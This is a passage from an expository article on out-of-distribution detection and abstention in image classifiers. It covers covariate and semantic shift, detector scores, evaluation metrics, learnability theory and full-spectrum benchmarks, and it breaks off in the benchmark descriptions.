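# Changes of appearance and changes of meaning as reasons for an AI system to refuse unfamiliar inputs

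## What covariate shift, semantic shift and abstention mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers build one by training a neural network on labelled examples. The source of those examples, with its own cameras, subjects and lighting, is the *training distribution*, and a new picture from the same source and the same classes is *in-distribution* (ID). In use, the classifier also receives pictures from elsewhere, and it assigns a class to these too because its list has no entry for "none of these". *Abstention*, also called refusal or rejection, lets the system decline to answer and pass the input to a person or to a safe default.

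Inputs can differ from a classifier's training data in two ways. *Covariate shift* is a change in how inputs look or were recorded that leaves the correct label unchanged. *Semantic shift* occurs when the correct label for an input is not one the classifier learned. For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a blurred photograph or a pencil drawing of a dog is an example of covariate shift, because "dog" is still the correct label. A photograph of a car is an example of semantic shift, because neither "cat" nor "dog" is correct.

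*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for refusal methods, makes the same point with a blurred dog and calls such pictures "covariate-shifted ID". A plainer name is *restyled familiar inputs*. Some writers use the broader term *out-of-distribution* (OOD) for both kinds of change. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) counts as OOD a kangaroo in front of a self-driving car trained on city streets, a familiar street in unfamiliar weather, and an in-between case, a vehicle with a large bullbar of a kind absent from the training data. In most benchmarks, though, OOD means only "from an untaught class".

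### The two shifts in symbols

Let $X$ stand for inputs and $Y$ for labels, so that a source of data is a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ alone. Semantic shift is a change in $P(Y)$, which also changes $P(X)$ because different classes look different, as cars do from cats and dogs. A detector that reacts to any change in $P(X)$ will therefore react to both.

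Statisticians usually define covariate shift by what stays fixed. If $p_0$ is the training distribution and $p^*$ the one in use, the assumption is

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x),$$

meaning that the rule from input to label holds while the mix of inputs changes. Amodei and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, call this assumption very strong and also untestable, since a system in use receives inputs without their labels. If the assumption fails, nothing in the inputs need reveal it.

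The survey's formula for semantic shift, a change in $P(Y)$, also includes changes that give no reason to refuse. If a kennel starts sending the cat-and-dog classifier nine dog images for every cat image, $P(Y)$ changes, but no new class has appeared. Refusal should depend on whether the correct label lies outside the taught set, $y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{ID}$, which is how Zhang and colleagues set up their benchmark.

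They also give a general definition, under which one distribution is OOD relative to a second if nearly all of the first's probability falls where the second has almost none. The definition covers inputs and labels jointly, so a car with the label "car" counts as OOD. Taken literally, the definition also includes a drawing with the label "dog" if the training set held only photographs, but the paper counts that drawing as in-distribution because "dog" is a taught label. The paper therefore uses the list of labels to draw the line by convention, and theorists dispute whether a detector could find the same line from the inputs.

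### Detectors, thresholds and outcomes

An *OOD detector* gives each input a score $S(x)$ and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. With scores written so that a higher number means a stranger input, the rule is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} 1 \ (\text{refuse}) & \text{if } S(x) \ge \lambda \\ 0 \ (\text{answer}) & \text{if } S(x) < \lambda \end{cases}$$

A *false alarm* occurs when the system flags an input it should have answered, and a *miss* occurs when it accepts an input it should have refused.

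| Input to the cat-and-dog classifier | Shift | If the system answers | If the system refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog photograph | none | right answer, if the label is "dog" | false alarm |
| Blurred dog photograph | covariate | right answer, if the label is "dog" | false alarm |
| Drawn dog | covariate | right answer, if the label is "dog" | false alarm |
| Car photograph | semantic | miss | right refusal |

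The last column depends on which goal is chosen. *New-class detection* aims to flag exactly the inputs from untaught classes, and *failure detection* aims to flag exactly the inputs that the model gets wrong, whatever the cause. If the classifier labels a drawing of a dog "cat", a failure detector should flag the drawing, but a new-class detector should not, because dog is a taught class. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed these as two related problems and tried one score on both.

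The early literature distinguished only loosely between covariate and semantic shift. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, using product reviews as OOD examples. A product review is also positive or negative, so by the definitions above the change from film to product reviews is covariate shift.

Untaught classes are called *near-OOD* if they are hard to tell from the taught ones, usually because they look similar, and *far-OOD* if they are easy to tell apart. For the cat-and-dog classifier, foxes would be near-OOD and cars far-OOD. When Zhang and colleagues use CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) as the familiar data, their far-OOD group consists of digits, textures and scenery, which differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level image statistics. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection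 with a thousand classes, they found no clear way to group by meaning and instead sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors did on them.

### AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly evaluate detectors with two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as stranger than a random ID input, so a detector that guesses scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%. FPR95 is one of the detector's two error rates, measured when the other is set to 5%.

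Suppose a tester gives the detector 20 ordinary pet photographs and 20 car photographs and sorts all forty by score, with this result:

| Rank, from least to most strange | Pictures |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 pets |
| 11–12 | 2 cars |
| 13–21 | 9 pets |
| 22–38 | 17 cars |
| 39 | 1 pet |
| 40 | 1 car |

Pairing each of the 20 cars with each of the 20 pets gives 400 pairs. The two low-ranked cars each score above 10 pets, the next seventeen each score above 19, and the last scores above all 20. That makes 20 + 323 + 20 = 363 correctly ordered pairs, so the AUROC is 363/400, or about 91%.

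FPR95 is less straightforward, because papers use two opposite conventions for which inputs count as positives in the "false positive rate" (FPR). *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) treats familiar inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. To accept 19 of the 20 pets, the tester puts the threshold just above rank 21. Two cars get through, so FPR95 is 10%. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD inputs as the positives, so FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. To catch 19 of the 20 cars, the threshold has to drop to rank 12, where the detector also flags ten pets, so FPR95 is 50% for the same detector and the same forty pictures. Jingkang Yang and Ziwei Liu co-wrote both papers, so even a shared author doesn't show which convention a paper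 uses. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

Neither number measures how many refusals will be justified in use. At the first threshold, the detector flags 5% of pets and catches 90% of cars. If only ten pictures in 10,000 show cars, it wrongly flags about 500 pets and catches nine cars. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is a poor guide when one group is much rarer than the other, so they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve.

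Both numbers also depend on which inputs count as familiar. Yang, Zhou and Liu introduced *full-spectrum detection*, a test in which restyled familiar inputs count as familiar and the detector should flag only untaught classes. Suppose we add ten drawn dogs to the forty pictures, and the same detector scores all ten above everything else while its scores for the original pictures stay the same. If the drawings count as familiar, the AUROC falls to 363 out of 600 pairs, about 61%. If they count as OOD, it rises to 563 out of 600, about 94%.

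### Five scores

Most of the detectors in the experiments to come use one of five scores, or a variant. Three of them start from the classifier's output. For an input $x$ and $K$ classes, the network first computes $K$ raw numbers, the *logits* $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

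The *maximum softmax probability*, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, is the largest of these, so the strangeness score is $S(x) = -\max_k p_k(x)$. This probability is a bad estimate of the chance that the classifier is right. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it gave real digits a higher average, and the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%.

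Softmax keeps only the differences between logits. If the cat-and-dog classifier computes 10 for "dog" and 2 for "cat" on one picture, and 5 and −3 on another, both get a confidence of 99.97%. The *maximum logit* score, $S(x) = -\max_k f_k(x)$, distinguishes them. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) gives a further reason to prefer this score. When there are hundreds of classes, softmax splits its probability among the many that look alike, so a clear photograph of a dog whose breed is hard to determine can get a low confidence although nothing about it is unfamiliar. Replacing softmax confidence with the maximum logit hardly changed average AUROC on CIFAR-10 (90.08% against 90.22%), but raised it from 76.0% to 85.8% for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene.

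The *energy* score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses all the logits:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

$T$ is a constant, often 1, and a higher energy means a less familiar input. With $T=1$, the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals $\max_k f_k(x) + E(x)$. Familiar inputs tend to have a higher top logit and a lower energy, so the two terms partly cancel. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number have softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. Across six OOD test sets, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut average FPR95 from 51% to 33%, with familiar inputs as the positives. Average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets.

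*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes what these scores pick up. The average logit is often similar for ID and OOD inputs, but on OOD inputs the top logit tends to be lower and the others higher, so the logits are closer together.

The remaining two scores measure distance among *features*, the list of numbers $h(x)$ that the network computes in its next-to-last layer. The *Mahalanobis* score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, takes the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, and finds the distance to the nearest class:

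$$S(x) = \min_c \, (h(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix gives less weight to directions in which training examples vary a lot. Lee and colleagues argue that softmax confidence can be high for an abnormal input simply because it lies far from the boundary between two classes, and that using distance avoids this problem. They also found that features from earlier layers often worked better than the final ones, and their full method combines several layers. This may matter for style, because Yang, Zhou and Liu point to evidence that the statistics of early layers reflect image style more than content.

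The *nearest-neighbour* score needs no assumption about the shape of each class. Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scale every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

$$S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) explains how to set the threshold. The user chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$, computes the score for each of the $n$ reference examples, sorts the scores, and takes the one at position $n(1-\alpha)$. With 10,000 examples and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is the 9,500th. The procedure needs only familiar data, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of every untaught class in advance. But the 5% rate holds only for more data like the reference set, so it doesn't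 limit false alarms for blurred or drawn dogs.

None of the five formulas has a term for the kind of shift. If a drawn dog and a car lie equally far from the training photographs in feature space, they get the same distance score.

### Which tasks target which shift

Several research communities worked separately on recognising unfamiliar data, under different names. The survey by Yang and colleagues arranges five tasks in one framework according to which shift the system should flag, whether the familiar data form one class or several, whether the system must also classify familiar inputs, and whether it receives all the data at once.

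| Task | Shift it should flag | Must it also classify familiar inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, sensory | covariate | no |
| Anomaly detection, semantic | semantic | no |
| Novelty detection | semantic | no |
| Open-set recognition | semantic | yes |
| OOD detection | semantic, in most work | usually |
| Outlier detection | either | no |

Sensory anomaly detection is used, for example, to spot forged artworks or defects on an assembly line, where the user wants to find changes in the surface of a familiar object. Outlier detection differs from the other tasks because it looks for odd items within a collection it already has in full, with no separate training stage.

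According to the survey, open-set recognition and OOD detection have the same goal, but researchers usually build benchmarks for them differently. Open-set recognition benchmarks split one dataset by class, for example training on six digits and testing on the other four. OOD detection benchmarks take their OOD inputs from entirely different datasets. These usually differ in cameras, framing and backgrounds as well as classes, so a good result doesn't show which change the detector reacted to.

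The survey does allow covariate shift as a reason to refuse in some settings. It cites game-playing systems that their designers never meant to transfer to another environment, privacy-sensitive uses, and high-risk tasks such as classifying medical images, where users may want predictions only for inputs that closely match the training distribution. It defines an OOD input more broadly as one to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Whether a refusal is correct therefore depends on the purpose of the system, and the same refusal can be a false alarm at one hospital and correct at another.

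### Refusal as a safeguard

The survey traces the idea of a reject option to early work on abstention with much simpler models. Amodei and colleagues made it part of the AI safety agenda in 2016. They worried that systems in new conditions perform badly without showing it. For example, a classifier might make a wrong diagnosis with such confidence that nobody sends the case to a doctor. They asked for systems that often perform well on a new distribution and detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act conservatively or ask a human.

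The agenda's examples include both covariate and semantic shift. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings makes confident errors on noisy ones, even though the words to transcribe are the same. A cleaning robot that has never encountered pets tries to wash one with soap. The cases are linked by their bad results, so the original proposal is closer to failure detection than to new-class detection. The agenda also acknowledges that there is not always time to ask a human.

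Taylor and colleagues (2016), in another safety agenda of the same year, treat refusal as a response to ambiguity. They retell a parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet from American tanks. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures were in sunshine and all the American ones were under cloud, so the network learned to detect brightness instead. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier to recognise that it has no example of a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and to ask. One framework they discuss, called KWIK ("knows what it knows"), keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and answers only where these hypotheses agree. On a sunny picture of an American tank, "tank type" and "brightness" give different answers, so the system asks for a label. Asking is sensible even though the tank belongs to a taught class and only the light has changed, because the training data cannot show whether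 the user cares about tank type or brightness. Efficient KWIK methods existed only for simple sets of hypotheses, and their guarantees require that one of the hypotheses be correct.

The same agenda proposes *conservative concepts*. If a system has to make screwdrivers and has learned the simplest rule that separates them from other objects, it might make extremely tiny ones, because they are cheap to make and fit the rule. A conservative concept would cover only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains the idea with numbers. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a concept and 4, 14 and 28 do not, "all odd numbers" fits the evidence, but it also admits −1 and enormous numbers. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits as well and admits far fewer numbers. The page suggests that a system could flag unusual steps in its plans for a user to check, instead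 of having to rule them out altogether.

The narrowest rule that fits 3, 5, 13 and 19 is the list itself, and a system using that rule would refuse every new case. Taylor and colleagues make the same point about screwdrivers. A system whose concept of a screwdriver covers only the training examples couldn't make a new screwdriver. They wanted a concept between the simplest and the smallest, and left open what would count as a reasonable choice.

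## Theory on whether a detector can tell a change of style from a change of meaning

### The line depends on the intended labels

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of dogs and vehicles receives a photograph of a cat. If the first class is "dog", the cat belongs to a new class and the system should refuse. If the first class is "animal", and dogs were simply the only animals in the training set, the cat belongs to a familiar class with a new appearance and the system should answer. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, use this example to show that a change of appearance is hard to tell from a change of meaning when a classifier's boundary also fits broader categories. They call the cat a "semantically-grounded covariate shift". When they collected test images of new classes, they tried to leave out any class that would be familiar under the broadest reading of the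 training labels.

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a draft set of university lecture notes, places new classes under both covariate shift and label shift. It lists new semantic classes under "feature shift", which it gives as another name for covariate shift. The next section then uses "label shift" for inputs whose labels do not overlap with those in the training set. The notes also count dog breeds missing from the training set as OOD, although "dog" is still the right label for them.

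The usual equation for covariate shift, $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$, doesn't settle these cases. A conditional probability is a ratio:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = \frac{p_0(x, y)}{p_0(x)}$$

If the training source never produces drawings, then for a drawing the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined and the equation is neither true nor false. The same goes for a car when the training source contains only pets. The equation is meaningful where the two sources overlap, for instance when a kennel sends familiar kinds of photographs in new proportions. To extend it to drawings, somebody has to assume a labelling rule for inputs outside the training data, and the training data don't determine which rule to assume. The formula for semantic shift in *ImageNet-OOD* requires that the training and test labels have no class in common, so it similarly depends on somebody having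 already decided whether the cat's label is "cat" or "animal".

### Two worlds with the same training data

A short proof makes the problem precise. Imagine two worlds in which a developer gives a system the same training set, with dog photographs marked "class 1" and vehicle photographs marked "class 2". The developer means "dog" by class 1 in world A and "animal" in world B. The system then receives the same cat photograph in both worlds.

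The detector can use only the training set and the photograph, which are identical in the two worlds, so it refuses with the same probability $q$ in both. Refusing is right in world A and wrong in world B, so the chance of an error is $1-q$ in A and $q$ in B, and these error rates always add up to one. A detector that never randomises is wrong in exactly one of the worlds, and one that tosses a coin is wrong half the time in each. More photographs of dogs and vehicles, a larger network or a better score would not help, because the detector's inputs would still be identical in the two worlds.

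The argument also applies to AUROC. Suppose class 1 could mean either of two things:

| What the developer means by class 1 | Drawn dog | Cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| a dog, in any medium | answer | refuse |
| a photograph of an animal | refuse | answer |

If a detector ranks a random cat photograph as stranger than a random drawn dog 90% of the time, its AUROC on these pictures is 90% when the cat photographs are the ones it should refuse and 10% when the drawn dogs are. These two scores average 50% for any detector.

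Extra information can show which world the system is in only if that information differs between the worlds. Drawings of dogs labelled "class 1" in the training set would rule out "photograph of an animal" as the meaning of class 1, and teaching cats as a separate class would rule out "animal". Labelling the class "dog" helps a system that has already learned from other data how people use the word. A developer can also state that blur or colour never changes a label, supply examples of pictures to refuse, or answer questions about doubtful cases. Unlabelled pictures from the place of use do not settle the question, because they show that cats are arriving but not whether the developer would put cats in class 1.

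The proof treats both worlds as possible, but in practice one meaning is often much more likely. Few people who label a picture "dog" mean "photograph of an animal". A detector can therefore do well if its design includes a good guess about what people usually mean. The proof shows only that this guess must come from outside the training set.

### What features and logits measure

Even when everyone agrees on the labels, the detector may lack the information it needs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this is normally true of detectors that use the features or logits of a classifier trained only on familiar classes. A distance score such as Mahalanobis measures how far an input's features are from those of the training examples. A logit score measures uncertainty about which familiar class to assign. Neither score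 is the probability that the input comes from an unfamiliar class.

Their clearest example is a small network that they trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The training task required the network to separate cats from machines, and features that distinguish cats from dogs would not have improved its accuracy. The network had in effect learned something close to "animal", and if the developer had meant "animal", accepting the dogs would have been correct.

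Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for each of four networks trained on ImageNet to find out how much of the error comes from such overlap. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the network's features for both familiar and OOD images, whereas ordinary detectors have no OOD images to train on. When tested on held-out images from the harder OOD sets, even the oracle could not clearly separate the two groups. Li and colleagues call the remaining gap, one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible error. That term is slightly too strong, because Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are not linear in the features. The linear oracle's failure therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent, but it does show that the information is not easy to read from the features.

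Distance scores also make errors because they count features that are irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues compressed the features of familiar and OOD images together into their main directions of variation, then kept the number of directions that gave the best Mahalanobis result. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the choice relied on the OOD images, and it didn't carry over to other OOD sets. With one network, the directions that best separated ImageNet from a set of new object classes made detection worse for textures and wildlife photographs. A developer therefore can't know which features to keep without knowing which new classes will arrive.

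Logit scores can lead a detector to reject familiar images and accept unfamiliar ones. Some ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network can reasonably be unsure of the label even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with pictures of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures, which are not an ImageNet class, as about familiar photographs. Across 14 networks, logit-score thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

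One example in the paper shows how easily even a critique of detectors can confuse the two kinds of shift. The paper takes a language model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, and tests it on a different dataset, SNLI. Detectors based on confidence scores accepted over 95% of the new examples, which the paper counts as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift by the definitions used here, and accepting an example is right whenever the model judges it correctly.

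### Whether the criticism extends to other detectors

Li and colleagues also tested several remedies that go beyond a classifier trained only on familiar data. One of them, *outlier exposure*, adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network towards equal class probabilities on them. This improved detection on most new-class benchmarks but lowered accuracy on restyled familiar inputs by more than 10%. A network trained to give low-confidence predictions on a wide range of unfamiliar pictures also gives them on drawings of dogs.

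Another remedy is to add an explicit "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. The "other" examples helped only with objects similar to them.

Bayesian methods and ensembles measure how much the plausible versions of a model disagree. This disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, although new classes do not become rarer. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, one such method got worse at detection as the training set grew.

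Pretraining on broad data weakens the criticism the most, because a network may have already learned to tell cats from dogs during pretraining. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining generally helps. But with DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet images, the oracle's error on new object classes was still above 5%, and the best practical score performed well below the oracle.

Generative models estimate $p(x)$, the probability of the input under the training source, instead of classifying. They have a different weakness, which is that a perfect model of the familiar data can detect OOD inputs less well than a wrong one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and OOD inputs follow one around 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from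 0, which gives an AUROC of about 86%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, in effect ranks inputs by how far right they lie, which gives about 92% because the OOD inputs happen to lie in that direction. By Bayes' rule, the best detector needs the ratio of $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ to $p(x)$, and familiar data supply only $p(x)$.

The criticism that features are missing applies mainly to networks trained on few classes, but the criticism that nobody has specified the OOD inputs applies to every method. The remedies help to the extent that they specify those inputs well.

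Li and colleagues also object to flagging covariate shift at all. Many users want a model to cope with noisy images or with scans from another hospital, and engineers choose network designs and training methods that keep predictions the same under such changes, so it makes little sense to use those predictions to detect the changes. This objection is persuasive when the model does cope. When it doesn't, a user may still want a warning, but because the prediction is likely to be wrong, not because the style has changed. The objection is also in tension with the paper's own recommendation to use methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, since a drawing does come from a different distribution than a set of photographs.

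### Guarantees for abstention

Learning theorists have mostly pursued a different goal, which is to guarantee few wrong answers whatever kind of shift occurs. Let $P$ be the source of the training inputs, $Q$ the source in use, and $f$ the rule that gives the correct label. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, allow $Q$ to be anything at all, even a source that an adversary designs. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples from $P$ and $n$ unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and has to make few errors on $Q$ while refusing few inputs from $P$. They call this *PQ learning*. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

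1. Train a classifier $h$ that fits the labelled examples.
2. Look for another rule $c$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled inputs.
3. Refuse every input on which $h$ and $c$ disagree, and repeat until no rule disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share of the inputs.

The proof relies on the correct rule $f$ being one of the candidates in step 2. If $h$ were still wrong on many of the accepted inputs, $f$ would disagree with $h$ there, and the search would continue. In the terms used above, $h$ and $c$ are two worlds consistent with the same training data, and the algorithm refuses inputs where they conflict.

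With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error rate on $Q$ is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and the refusal rate on $P$ is at most $\epsilon^*$, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d \ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8 \ln (16/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the set of candidate rules, the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. With $d = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, $\epsilon^*$ is about 10%. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula gives no useful guarantee for them at ordinary sample sizes.

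The guarantee requires unlabelled inputs from the place of use and a rule $f$ that belongs to a known set of rules with a limited VC dimension. Most importantly, the same rule $f$ must be correct in training and in use. New classes violate this assumption, because no rule that outputs only "cat" or "dog" is correct for a car. Whether the theorem applies can depend on the labels, as in the paper's example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019, which include no cases of COVID-19. The theorem can apply if the labels are "normal" and "abnormal", because one rule covers old and new scans, but it does not apply if the labels are names of diseases, because COVID-19 is then a new class.

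A change of labels can rescue the assumption. Let $f$ say only whether an input belongs to a taught class, so that every training example has the answer "yes". One rule then covers cars as well, and Goldwasser and colleagues mention such one-sided training sets as a useful form of anomaly detection. But the candidate rules may then include "only photographs belong to taught classes", which fits the training data perfectly, and the algorithm will refuse drawn dogs along with cars. The guarantee does not treat this as a fault, since it limits refusals on $P$ only. For inputs in use the limit is

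$$\text{refusals on } Q \;\le\; \text{refusals on } P + |P - Q|_{TV}$$

The last term, the *total variation distance*, runs from 0 for identical sources to 1 for sources with no overlap. If 40% of the inputs a system receives are drawings and the rest are like the training photographs, the distance is 0.4. A system that refuses every drawing then stays within the limit.

Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on eight lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on an equal mixture of lower-case letters and capitals. A simple version of their method kept errors low and refused mostly capitals. They note that some datasets put "a" and "A" in one class and others separate them. In their experiment the two shared a class, so the refused capitals were familiar letters in a new style. The method therefore succeeded at avoiding errors, but as a detector of new classes it would have raised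 many false alarms.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, put a price on refusal. A wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs $\alpha$. Their algorithm considers every rule that fits the training data and chooses refusals so as to minimise the worst average loss that any of these rules could cause. In the case of the cat, an answer could cost 1 and a refusal costs $\alpha$ in either world, so the algorithm refuses if $\alpha$ is below 1. The expected loss is at most

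$$\alpha \, |P - Q|_{TV} + \frac{2d \log_2 3n}{n}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, a distance of 0.1 and the same $d$ and $n$ as before, this is about 0.014. The second term is much smaller than $\epsilon^*$ because the method does not limit refusals on $P$ separately. The same assumption about $f$ excludes new classes here too.

Kalai and Kanade warn against the simpler policy of refusing every input whose label the training data don't determine. A system that followed it could refuse everything, even when the distribution of inputs hasn't shifted, much as a concept of "screwdriver" that covers only the training examples would exclude every new screwdriver. Their algorithm avoids this by using the average loss over a batch of inputs.

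*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021), a companion paper by the same two authors, gives a minimal example. The candidate rules are straight lines through the centre of a plane, with one label on each side. The training inputs are two opposite points, $u$ and $-u$, and another opposite pair, $v$ and $-v$, appears in use. Labels for the first pair give no information about labels for the second, so a careful system has to refuse the second pair. But no line through the centre separates the two pairs, so a detector limited to such lines can't tell them apart directly. It can if it first splits the points by predicted label. The paper builds a general algorithm on this idea, and also gives evidence that PQ learning is computationally harder than ordinary learning for some simple sets of rules. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives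 the first complete algorithms that stay efficient on high-dimensional inputs for several basic sets of rules, including straight-line boundaries.

### When new-class detection is learnable

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies new classes directly, extending *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). The taught labels are $1, \dots, K$, and every OOD input has the label $K+1$. The learner receives only labelled familiar examples, without OOD examples or unlabelled inputs from the place of use. No rule has to carry over from the training data to the new inputs. Detection is *learnable* over a set of possible situations if one algorithm's error approaches the best achievable error as the training set grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

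Without restrictions on the situations, detection is not learnable. The obstacle is overlap. If the same picture can come from either the familiar or the OOD source, the best verdict depends on how common OOD inputs are, and the training data contain no information about that. Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. For every share $\alpha$ of OOD inputs, the lowest achievable error must satisfy

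$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ are the errors on familiar and OOD inputs. In words, a detector must be able to do as well on both groups together as separate detectors could do on each.

Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection is unlearnable when the candidate detectors have a finite VC dimension, can accept infinitely many inputs, and include, for any given input, at least one that refuses it. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable, but it doesn't make detection learnable here because a finite training set leaves gaps, and a new class could fall in any of them.

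Fang and colleagues also prove that, if there are only finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when each familiar distribution has a detector that is nearly the best both on it and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. As in the two-worlds argument, the same detector has to work in every situation that shares the same training data. The paper concludes that detection is learnable for images when OOD pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both meaning and style, so nobody needs to tell the two shifts apart. The set-up leaves out restyled familiar inputs. A drawing of a dog doesn't come from the familiar source if that source contains only photographs, and it can't have the label $K+1$ because "dog" is a taught class.

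Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed may vary between situations. They prove that the absence of overlap is still not enough to make detection learnable, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection is learnable if every OOD input lies more than some fixed distance $\tau$ from the familiar ones, or if there is no overlap and either source has a smooth probability density. Their basic procedure accepts an input only if it is not OOD in any situation that could have produced the training examples. With a fixed gap, this procedure is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$, which accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example.

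Garov and Chaudhuri define the problem without class labels, and they mention both different labels and different styles as reasons two sources might lie apart. Their theorem would give a way to detect new classes only in a feature space where drawings of dogs lie within $\tau$ of the training photographs and every class absent from training lies farther away. In the network that Li and colleagues trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, dogs were a new class but lay among the cats, so no value of $\tau$ would have worked.

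## Benchmarks that mix restyled familiar images with new classes

Full-spectrum benchmarks test whether detectors rank restyled images of the training classes as more familiar than images of new classes. They add restyled images, such as drawings and blurred photographs, to the familiar test images. Older benchmarks could not test this because their familiar test images looked like the training images.

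### The DIGITS, OBJECTS and COVID tests

Yang and colleagues built the first three such benchmarks in 2022. In each, they trained a classifier on one collection of images and tested detectors on four groups.

| Benchmark | Ordinary familiar images | Restyled familiar images | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITS | handwritten digits (MNIST) | other handwritten digits (USPS), photographed house numbers (SVHN) | letters (notMNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST) | textures, objects, scenes |
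| OBJECTS | CIFAR-10 | corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes | other small photographs (CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet) | digits, clothing, textures, corrupted CIFAR-100 pictures |
| COVID | chest X-rays from one Spanish collection | chest X-rays from two other sources | bone X-rays, Covid CT scans | digits, textures, everyday photographs |

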